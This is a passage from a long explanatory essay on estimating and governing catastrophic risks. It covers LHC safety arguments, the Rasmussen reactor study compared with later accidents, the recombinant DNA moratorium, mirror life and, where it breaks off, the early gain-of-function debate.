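In August 2008, a few weeks before the LHC was due to start, Ellis told colleagues at CERN that the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working, and that they would soon know the safety group had been right. An electrical fault then damaged the collider before it had produced any collisions, and repairs took more than a year. The LHC ran at up to 8 trillion electronvolts (TeV) in its first run and reached 13 TeV in 2015, close to its design energy of 14 TeV.

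The Earth's survival since then rules out a catastrophe that would have been quick and likely. It also counts against the chaos theorist Otto Rössler's calculation that black holes from the LHC might destroy the Earth a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. But as Johnson pointed out at the time, it cannot rule out the slowest scenarios, since a black hole that needs 300,000 years to grow would not be noticeable yet.

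Even for fast disasters, the record of safe operation is weak evidence on its own. If ten safe years count as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a disaster in the next ten years is 95%. The cosmic-ray argument, despite its gaps, draws on far more collisions than any collider will produce. The record also has the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom described, because nobody would have survived to report a failure.

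Running a collider can provide better evidence by testing the theory behind the safety case. CERN's committee reported that seven years of data from RHIC fitted a model in which particles emerge as if from a hot gas at a limiting temperature. In that model, strangelets are even less likely to form at the LHC than at RHIC. Because this evidence is about the mechanism, it can support a much lower probability than a count of safe years can, but collecting it meant running RHIC and accepting the risk first.

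Plaga proposed raising the LHC's energy in small steps, so that physicists could learn from each level before moving to the next. CERN did begin at half the design energy, but only because an electrical fault had damaged the collider.

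## Nuclear reactors: accident odds estimated before the major accidents

Nuclear engineers, like the collider physicists, calculated the odds of a disaster before one had occurred. Serious reactor accidents followed, so the engineers' calculation can be compared with what happened. The physicists' bounds can't be checked this way because there has been no collider disaster.

The most feared accident was a core melt. The uranium fuel in a reactor's core keeps giving off heat even after operators stop the chain reaction. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. Engineers express the frequency of such accidents per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year.

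In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

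The commission wanted something more convincing to persuade the public that accidents were very unlikely. Until the late 1960s, however, engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to show this, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study. About 60 people worked on it for three years. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. American plants of the kind it covered had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel.

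### How the calculation worked

Rasmussen's team started with event trees. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. In the team's simplified example, a large pipe breaks, and the outcome depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes escaped radioactivity, and the containment building around the reactor. Two outcomes for each of the four systems give 2^4 = 16 paths. But the other systems cannot work without electricity, so the analyst can delete many of the paths. The probability of each remaining path is the probability of the broken pipe multiplied by the probability of each later failure along it.

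Fault trees supply those failure probabilities by working backwards from a system's failure to its causes. Safety systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for their controls. Losing either disables them, so the analyst adds the two probabilities (0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002). Alternating current fails only if both the grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The tree continues downwards until it reaches parts with known failure rates, such as valves and relays.

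Reactors had not run long enough to provide most of these rates, so the team took many from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. Each rate was given as a range, and the top was typically 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty in each system's result.

One of the paths began with a loss of grid power, which the team expected to happen 0.2 times a year at a plant. They put the probability that the backup pumps supplying cooling water would then fail at 0.00015, and the probability that the grid would stay down for more than an hour at 0.2. Multiplying the three gives 0.000006, or six core melts per million reactor-years. With the grid working, the pumps' probability of failure was only 0.00004. Using that figure by mistake would have made the estimate almost four times too low.

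### Two safety systems with a shared weakness

That mistake can be far larger when an analyst multiplies the failure rates of two safety systems. Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, as the team estimated. Either of two cooling systems can save the core, and each fails once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the core melts at a rate of 10^-3 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-9 per reactor-year.

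Now suppose one crew maintains both systems and occasionally leaves the same valve closed on each. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several systems. If it accounts for a tenth of each system's failures, it disables both with a probability of 0.1 × 10^-3 = 10^-4. The probability that both fail for separate reasons is (0.9 × 10^-3)^2, or about 8 × 10^-7.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both systems fail | Core melts per reactor-year |
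|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10^-6 | 1 × 10^-9 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| 10% | 1 × 10^-4 | 1 × 10^-7 |
| All | 1 × 10^-3 | 1 × 10^-6 |

Each system on its own is equally reliable in every row, so records of single failures would not reveal which row is right.

Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and searched for common causes at every stage. Where they could not measure the effect, they sometimes calculated two extremes and took the geometric mean (the square root of their product). They did this for the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. The probability was 10^-12 if the rods failed independently and 10^-6 if one failure in a hundred affected all the rods, which gives a geometric mean of 10^-9.

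In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower extreme absurd and saw no reason to place the truth halfway between the two extremes on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the extremes is 5 × 10^-7, 500 times the logarithmic midpoint.

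### The estimate and its critics

Rasmussen's team combined all the paths and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year. They thought the true rate almost certainly did not exceed 3 × 10^-4, about one in 3,300. Their central estimate was 50 times the often-quoted figure of one in a million.

The Reactor Safety Study predicted that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. Its executive summary put the chance of an accident at any of 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many Americans. This comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not cancers that might appear over the following decades.

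Lewis and colleagues called the method an important advance but thought Rasmussen's team had placed too much confidence in its results. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common causes. Rasmussen's team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100 without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of the other reactors lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in one of the two it had studied.

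No one could prove that the trees included every important path, and the group was divided on how much this mattered. Some members thought that missing paths would raise the total by a small factor at most, while others worried that an important one would still turn up. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate well below the limit set by experience. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were.

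The nuclear industry thought the estimate was, if anything, too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the estimated core-melt rate was probably 12 times too high and could not be more than four times too low. But it found that the error range was too small by a factor of 13.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. In a policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. The NRC still wanted its staff to use the method more widely where there was enough data, especially to compare accident paths.

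### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a pressure-relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water as if a small pipe had broken. The operators believed from misleading instrument readings that the reactor had too much water, so they turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

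Many engineers had concentrated on the risk of a large pipe suddenly breaking. Rasmussen's team had found that small breaks contributed more to the risk, because they were about ten times as likely and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. The team had also estimated that relief valves would stick open about once in every hundred times they opened, and found that human error and maintenance were important causes of failure in roughly half the safety systems. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these problems.

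The team had not fully anticipated that operators would deliberately turn down a working system, as they did at Three Mile Island. The human errors in its calculations were typically omissions, such as forgetting to open a valve.

The accident also came earlier than the study's estimates would suggest. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time is about 1.5%, and at the study's upper limit it is about 9%. A single accident could still have been bad luck. According to the NRC's history, the accident rescued the study by reviving interest in its method.

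### The accident record

The newest published count, in Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, is ten core-damage accidents in more than 19,000 reactor-years through 2021. That is one per 1,900 reactor-years, about ten times the rate the study estimated.

At the central estimate of one in 20,000, the expected number of accidents is about one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. At the study's upper limit of 3 × 10^-4, the expected number is 5.7, and the chance of ten or more is about 6%. The central estimate is therefore far too low for the world's reactors as a whole, though the upper limit could be right.

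The result depends on what one counts. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan, which Visualizing Energy treats as one accident. The American row below uses about 4,500 reactor-years in total.

| What is counted | Number | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| All core damage, with Fukushima as three | 12 | 1 in 1,600 |
| All core damage, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 1 in 1,900 |
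| Reactors lost at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| The same three disasters, each counted once | 3 | 1 in 6,300 |
| American commercial water-cooled plants only | 1 | 1 in 4,500 |

Counting Fukushima as three meltdowns makes sense for finding out how many reactors melt down. For a statistical test of the estimate, it is better to count it as one event, because the three meltdowns had the same cause.

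In the study's defence, Rasmussen's team analysed two American water-cooled designs, extended the results only to the first 100 American plants, and excluded reactors cooled by gas or liquid metal. The estimate therefore does not cover accidents such as the one in 1966 at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, or the one at Chernobyl, which had a very different Soviet design. The American record alone is consistent with the estimate, since odds of one in 20,000 per reactor-year give a 20% chance of at least one core melt in 4,500 reactor-years.

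Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were American-designed boiling-water reactors, one of the two types Rasmussen's team had studied. The accident undermines the claim that the team had found all the important causes of accidents for this type of reactor. Including it does not give an exact rate for American plants, however, because they have different sites and flood defences.

The rate has probably also changed over time. Visualizing Energy argues that today's risk is significantly lower than one in 1,900. The absence of major accidents between Fukushima and the end of 2021 gives this some support. At the old rate, we would have expected two or three in that period with around 450 reactors running, and the chance of having none was about 8%.

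*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* uses a broader count, which ranks accidents by their cost in dollars and covers the whole nuclear fuel cycle. It includes more than three times as many accidents as studies based only on the official severity scale. This count is useful for judging the industry's total losses, but it cannot be used to test an estimate of core melts.

### What the trees left out

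At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of cooling after a shutdown as a leading cause of core melts in boiling-water reactors, so their analysis included the last steps of the accident. But they had dismissed floods, earthquakes and tidal waves as minor causes, largely because the rules required plants to withstand them. They had also put the chance of restoring grid power within an hour at 80%, but at Fukushima it took more than a week. Because they calculated the risk one reactor at a time, they did not consider that a single wave could lead to three core melts.

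In March 1975, before the study was finished, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through electrical cables that served several safety systems. The study team had already judged fires to be unimportant. A quick calculation suggested that fires like this one would add about 20% to the core-melt rate, and the team kept to its judgement because the increase was within the study's margin of error. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that either fires or earthquakes were negligible.

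Leaving out an accident path always makes the total estimated probability too low. Other choices biased it upward. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising, although those at Browns Ferry had done so successfully. Nobody in 1978 could tell which effect was larger. The later accident record suggests that the omissions had the larger effect, at least for the world's reactors as a whole.

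### What an estimate built from parts is good for

The method was most useful for finding weak points. In one reactor, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes that were too weak to hold it. If one valve failed, nobody would notice until the second failed too. The team calculated that testing the valves monthly would make this accident about 20 times less likely, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. The advice to test was sound even if the absolute probability was wrong by a factor of ten, because it depended on comparing the same plant with and without the test.

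The team's overall estimate was also more accurate than the earlier poll of experts. The world record of one in 1,900 is about ten times the team's estimate but more than 500 times the poll's one in a million. For an accident that had never happened in this type of plant, a calculation from parts was a real improvement on intuition. A decision-maker in 1975 would have been wise to treat the estimate as uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and to check whether the decision would still be right if the true rate were at the high end of that range.

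Much lower figures deserve less trust, because a single missing cause can add more risk than all the causes in the calculation combined. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, reports that the manufacturer Areva estimated one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR design. Newer reactors may well be much safer than those of the 1970s, but by the 3/n rule, supporting Areva's figure from experience alone would take 4.8 million reactor-years without such an accident, or more than 10,000 years with all of today's reactors. If the designers had overlooked a cause that melts a core once in 100,000 reactor-years, the true rate would be about 17 times their estimate.

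## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: pauses called by the researchers

The biologists who learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s had no equivalent of the pump and valve failure rates that reactor engineers could start from. Nobody knew whether a bacterium with foreign genes could start an epidemic, so the biologists stopped some of their own experiments. In December 2024, another group of biologists called for a halt to efforts to create "mirror life", a kind of organism that nobody has made yet.

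Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources. In a typical experiment, they cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, insert a piece from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new piece every time it divides. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, notes that the foreign piece is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA. Researchers worried that even one added gene might be enough to do harm.

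### The Berg letter

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made a recombinant molecule that included DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals. The case study *The Asilomar Conference* describes the natural next step as putting the molecule into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg held off. The following year, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. In April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to draft a reply.

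On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria, which might spread cancer genes through the bacteria in people's intestines. They recommended caution, but not a halt, for experiments with other animal DNA.

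The signatories gave no probability and admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the moratorium (a temporary halt) to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

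Some of the signatories, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique, so the pause they called for also applied to their own work. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says everyone observed the moratorium.

### Matching containment to a guess

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with journalists present. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with suitable containment. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the central rule that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected the estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted protection to start high and change as evidence came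 in.

The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains the two kinds of barrier they combined. Physical containment had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures. P3 laboratories had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air flowed inwards. In P4 laboratories, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

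Biological containment meant using a host organism that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers weakened K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Laboratory tests had to show that the inserted genes would survive outside in no more than one in 100 million bacteria. EK3 also required tests in animals.

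The guidelines assigned two levels to each class of experiment. The examples below are for experiments in which researchers inserted unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA without knowing which genes the fragments contained.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
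| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Nobody had measured these risks, but there were reasons for ranking them in this order. Primate tissue might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature had presumably already produced most of the combinations a laboratory could make. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders is of the same type.

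Multiplying the number of bacteria that escape by their survival rate gives the expected number of survivors, and so shows how much protection the weakened host provided. Singer took a typical accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escape from an EK2 experiment, the expected number of survivors is at most 1,000 × 10^-8 = 10^-5, or one survivor per 100,000 such accidents. But a dense culture holds around a billion bacteria per millilitre, or about 10^13 in ten litres, so losing all ten litres could leave 100,000 survivors. The guidelines generally limited cultures to ten litres if researchers knew that the inserted DNA made a harmful product.

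Both barriers could also fail from a common cause. For example, a careless laboratory might let ordinary *E. coli* contaminate its weakened strain and then spill the mixture.

The NIH banned a few experiments, such as those using genes for the deadliest toxins or DNA from the more dangerous pathogens. Singer concedes that a P4 laboratory and a weakened host could probably have contained these too. The NIH banned them because it gave more weight to how bad the consequences would be if containment failed than to how likely failure was. The British guidelines of the same year did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

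### Testing the fear

Some evidence was available from the start. In the 1950s, doctors had unknowingly injected millions of people with SV40 because it had contaminated early polio vaccines. Singer reported that these people still showed no sign of related illness. This was reassuring about the virus but did not show what its genes would do inside gut bacteria. Researchers also knew of at least one case in which someone swallowed 100 billion particles of lambda, a virus that scientists used to carry genes into bacteria, and none were detectable in the faeces afterwards.

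In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. Talbot describes a consensus that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A bacterium needs many abilities working together to cause disease, including the ability to settle in the body, and K-12 lacked several of them.

Wallace Rowe, a virologist on the NIH's advisory committee, and his colleague Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a small amount is easy to detect. They inserted its DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The mice did not become infected, as they should have if the bacteria could deliver a working virus. Injecting certain forms of the recombinant DNA without the bacteria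 did infect some mice, though much less easily than the virus itself.

Most experts concluded that putting a virus's genes into K-12 made the genes less dangerous. Critics pointed to the injections and argued that the technique had opened a new, though poor, route of infection. Stuart Levy found that supposedly disabled strains survived in people better than expected, and in 1979 one member of the NIH's committee argued that results like these did not justify a broad exemption for K-12.

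The tests did leave gaps, as the critics said. But Levy's finding was about survival, and the surviving bacteria would be harmful only if they also made people ill. The polyoma experiment came closer to testing for illness, although it covered only one virus in one host.

The congressional analyst Judith Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records how the NIH relaxed its rules.

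| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, exemptions for the least hazardous experiments, and a procedure for revising the rules |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, and less reporting to the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments in other hosts |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Further revision, with the rules still binding on institutions that received NIH money |

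About 80% of experiments used K-12, so the exemption for it covered most of the field. The NIH had largely followed the evidence, since K-12 was also the host researchers had studied most.

By 1983, Talbot could cite more than ten years of experiments and millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard. If a million of those clones count as independent trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about three in a million on the chance of detectable harm per clone. But researchers had grown many of the clones under containment and had avoided the most dangerous genes. The record is therefore evidence that the work they did was safe under the rules they followed, but it gives little information about the experiments they avoided.

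### Was the pause justified?

By 1979, as evidence came in, Berg doubted that he would have raised the alarm in the same way if he had known that researchers would settle on K-12 and on loops of DNA that do not spread by themselves. Judith Johnson reports that many people had come to think the early risk estimates were exaggerated.

That does not make the moratorium a mistake, because in 1974 nobody knew which hosts researchers would choose, and the halt on the two types of experiment lasted only seven months before Asilomar. The stricter containment that followed did more harm, because it slowed useful research for years. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 host for approval, so researchers could start work with primate DNA only if they had access to one of the few P4 laboratories.

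Other critics thought the scientists had kept too much control. The people who organised Asilomar used the technique themselves, and the NIH both funded the research and wrote the rules. The first advisory committee consisted of 14 scientists. It added two lay members in 1976, and from 1978 at least six of its 25 voting members had to have expertise in areas such as law, public health or the environment. Local safety committees also had to include two people from outside the institution.

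Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides the best evidence on whether outsiders would have decided differently. In 1976 its city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months and appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a community worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. One board in a university city doesn't represent everyone, but its recommendation suggests that people with no stake in the research could also find the rules acceptable.

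Asilomar also had a narrow agenda, which covered accidental harm but not deliberate misuse or wider ethical questions about changing living things. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the conference's broader implications remain controversial. But the organisers could hardly have settled the wider questions in a few days, and experiments could help to answer a narrow question about containment.

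The neglect of weapons is harder to defend. In June 1982 the NIH's committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because a 1972 international convention already covered it. The Soviet Union had joined that convention but was secretly running a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. An NIH rule would not have stopped that programme, but the committee treated a prohibition on paper as if it had removed the danger. When scientists, ethicists and policy specialists met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, they put biological weapons on the agenda and also discussed mirror life.

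### Why researchers turned against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed sugars and their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

Mirror organisms once appealed to biologists because they seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) recounts how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis presented them in their book *Regenesis* as a separate form of life that would not interact with ours. Industry could use mirror organisms without worrying that natural viruses would infect them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about three million dollars to a project to "design, construct, and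 safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

Five years later, Church and recipients of that grant were among the 38 scientists who argued that nobody should make a mirror organism. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) realised that the separateness could protect the organism from us instead of protecting us from it. Immune systems recognise invading bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses and microbes that attack bacteria also depend on molecular shape. Mirror bacteria might therefore evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, cause fatal infections, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

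The authors did not estimate how probable this was. They wrote that mirror organisms should not be made, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. In slides for the National Academies (2025), members of the group put the creation of mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author, mentions estimates of 10 to 50 years in *The story of mirror life* (2025).

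Most reviewers of the collider risks wanted the experiments to go ahead. Several scientists who wrote the mirror life warning had also wanted to do the work they came to oppose, so self-interest does not explain their conclusion well. This makes their judgement more credible but does not show that it is correct. Some of them have since co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports work on the issue, so they now have some stake in others taking the danger seriously.

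### The response in 2025 and 2026

The Debrief reports that nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025. The University of Manchester also hosted discussions. In September the US National Academies held a two-day workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026, according to ECOticias, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to develop rules and clarify which research should be off limits.

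Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), two microbiologists who had not signed the original warning, reached a similar conclusion in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*. They applied a framework they had developed for experiments on infectious agents and judged that mirror molecules were worth pursuing, but that the potential risks of mirror organisms currently far outweighed the benefits.

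On 20 July 2026 the US government adopted its first explicit restriction on creating mirror organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) deals mainly with making pathogens more dangerous, but it includes "creation of mirror organisms" in its definition of research that federal agencies may not fund. The policy does not make the work illegal. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, but warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for funding.

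Eleven days later, RAND, an American research organisation, published a broader proposal. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists behind the 2024 warning did not believe anyone was actively trying to make mirror bacteria. Both may be true, since a laboratory can have a long-term goal of making the organism without yet trying to make it.

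### The sceptics and the dispute over the line

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, some researchers think scientists should not call for moratoriums so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. These researchers can cite recombinant DNA, where experts became much less worried once they had data.

There is also a biological reason to doubt the danger. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it might starve. "Confronting risks of mirror life" counters that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a population with few predators could grow even if such food were scarce. Nobody has measured the balance between scarce food and few predators in a living mirror organism.

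Others worry about what would be lost under a ban. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) objects that discussion has concentrated on the dangers, and *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, argues for weighing the potential benefits as well. But the main medical hope lies in individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly than natural ones. These molecules cannot reproduce, and a ban limited to whole organisms would still allow research on them. The case for making the organism therefore has to rest on benefits that molecules cannot provide, such as a better understanding of why life has the handedness it does.

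Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees that creating a mirror organism is a very bad idea. That agreement has not settled what to do about the research that could lead to one. Methods that help chemists make mirror drugs may also bring a mirror cell closer, and so may research on non-mirror artificial cells. Restricting research at an early stage will block useful work that might never lead to a mirror organism. If regulators prohibit only the last step, a laboratory could legally do nearly everything before it, and someone would have to notice in time to stop the laboratory from finishing.

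In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Szostak favours rules that spare valuable research but slow or block anyone trying to make mirror bacteria. The aim is sensible, but such rules depend on identifying what researchers intend, and the same experiment can serve either purpose.

The American policy does not define a mirror organism, and it says research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. A single early step towards a mirror cell would probably fall below this plausibility threshold, even if many such steps together would make the organism feasible to build.

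### A fear that experiments cannot settle safely

Rowe and Martin could test recombinant DNA without creating the full danger they were investigating. They used a mouse virus, a weakened host and a high-containment laboratory, so if they had been wrong, some mice would probably have become sick. Other researchers could then move gradually to less restrictive conditions. The moratorium could end because researchers could meet its requirements.

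For mirror life, researchers can test only parts of the argument in this way. For instance, they can test whether immune cells respond to mirror molecules. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026) found in computer models that existing antibiotics bind more weakly to mirror versions of their targets. This supports one part of the warning, but a molecular simulation cannot show how an infection would develop in a patient.

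Such tests could lower the estimated risk substantially. If they showed that immune systems recognise many mirror molecules well, the most alarming scenario would become less likely. But someone would have to make a complete mirror bacterium to find out whether it could live in a body or in soil. Making a weakened version would not avoid the problem, because the knowledge needed would also help someone make a hardier one.

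Even gathering indirect evidence may carry some risk. Longterm Wiki's *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* summarises a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on how to give policymakers better evidence without bringing the threat closer. Preparing to detect mirror organisms is one way to reduce the harm if prevention fails, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) proposes a light-based method.

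A moratorium on mirror life could therefore last indefinitely, which would be hard to accept if the organisms promised large benefits. "Confronting risks of mirror life" describes the benefits as limited and the possible harm as irreversible. On those assumptions, waiting gives up little, even if the probability of disaster is low. Someone who expects major benefits from mirror organisms, or thinks they would quickly starve, would have more reason to object.

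Both pauses were easier because they came early. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues noted that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Researchers gave up experiments and perhaps some prestige, but no company lost sales. Companies soon had a stake in the technology, though. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms.

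Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, some of which would have extended the rules to private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily. Growing commercial interest may have made legislation harder to pass, but experts were also becoming less worried, so the bills' failure does not show which mattered more.

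Mirror life is at an even earlier stage, since nobody can yet make the organism and the commercial interest is mostly in molecules. The researchers who stopped pursuing it gave up a scientific ambition but had no working product to lose. People who call for a pause in AI development often cite Asilomar, but neither group of biologists had to persuade companies to stop selling a product that already earned them money.

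## Gain-of-function research: from risk estimates to a funding ban

The rules on recombinant DNA loosened as experiments eased the fears behind them, but the rules on gain-of-function research have become stricter. Some virologists in this field make dangerous viruses spread more easily to learn how the same change might happen in nature. In 2011 their work set off a dispute over the odds of a laboratory-made pandemic, and in July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments.

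Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most such work is not dangerous. In this dispute, the phrase usually means experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that the double meaning complicated policy and public debate for a decade.

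### The ferret experiments and two pauses

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the teams were looking for genetic markers of spread between mammals, so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses. The experiments would also show whether a contagious form of H5N1 was possible.

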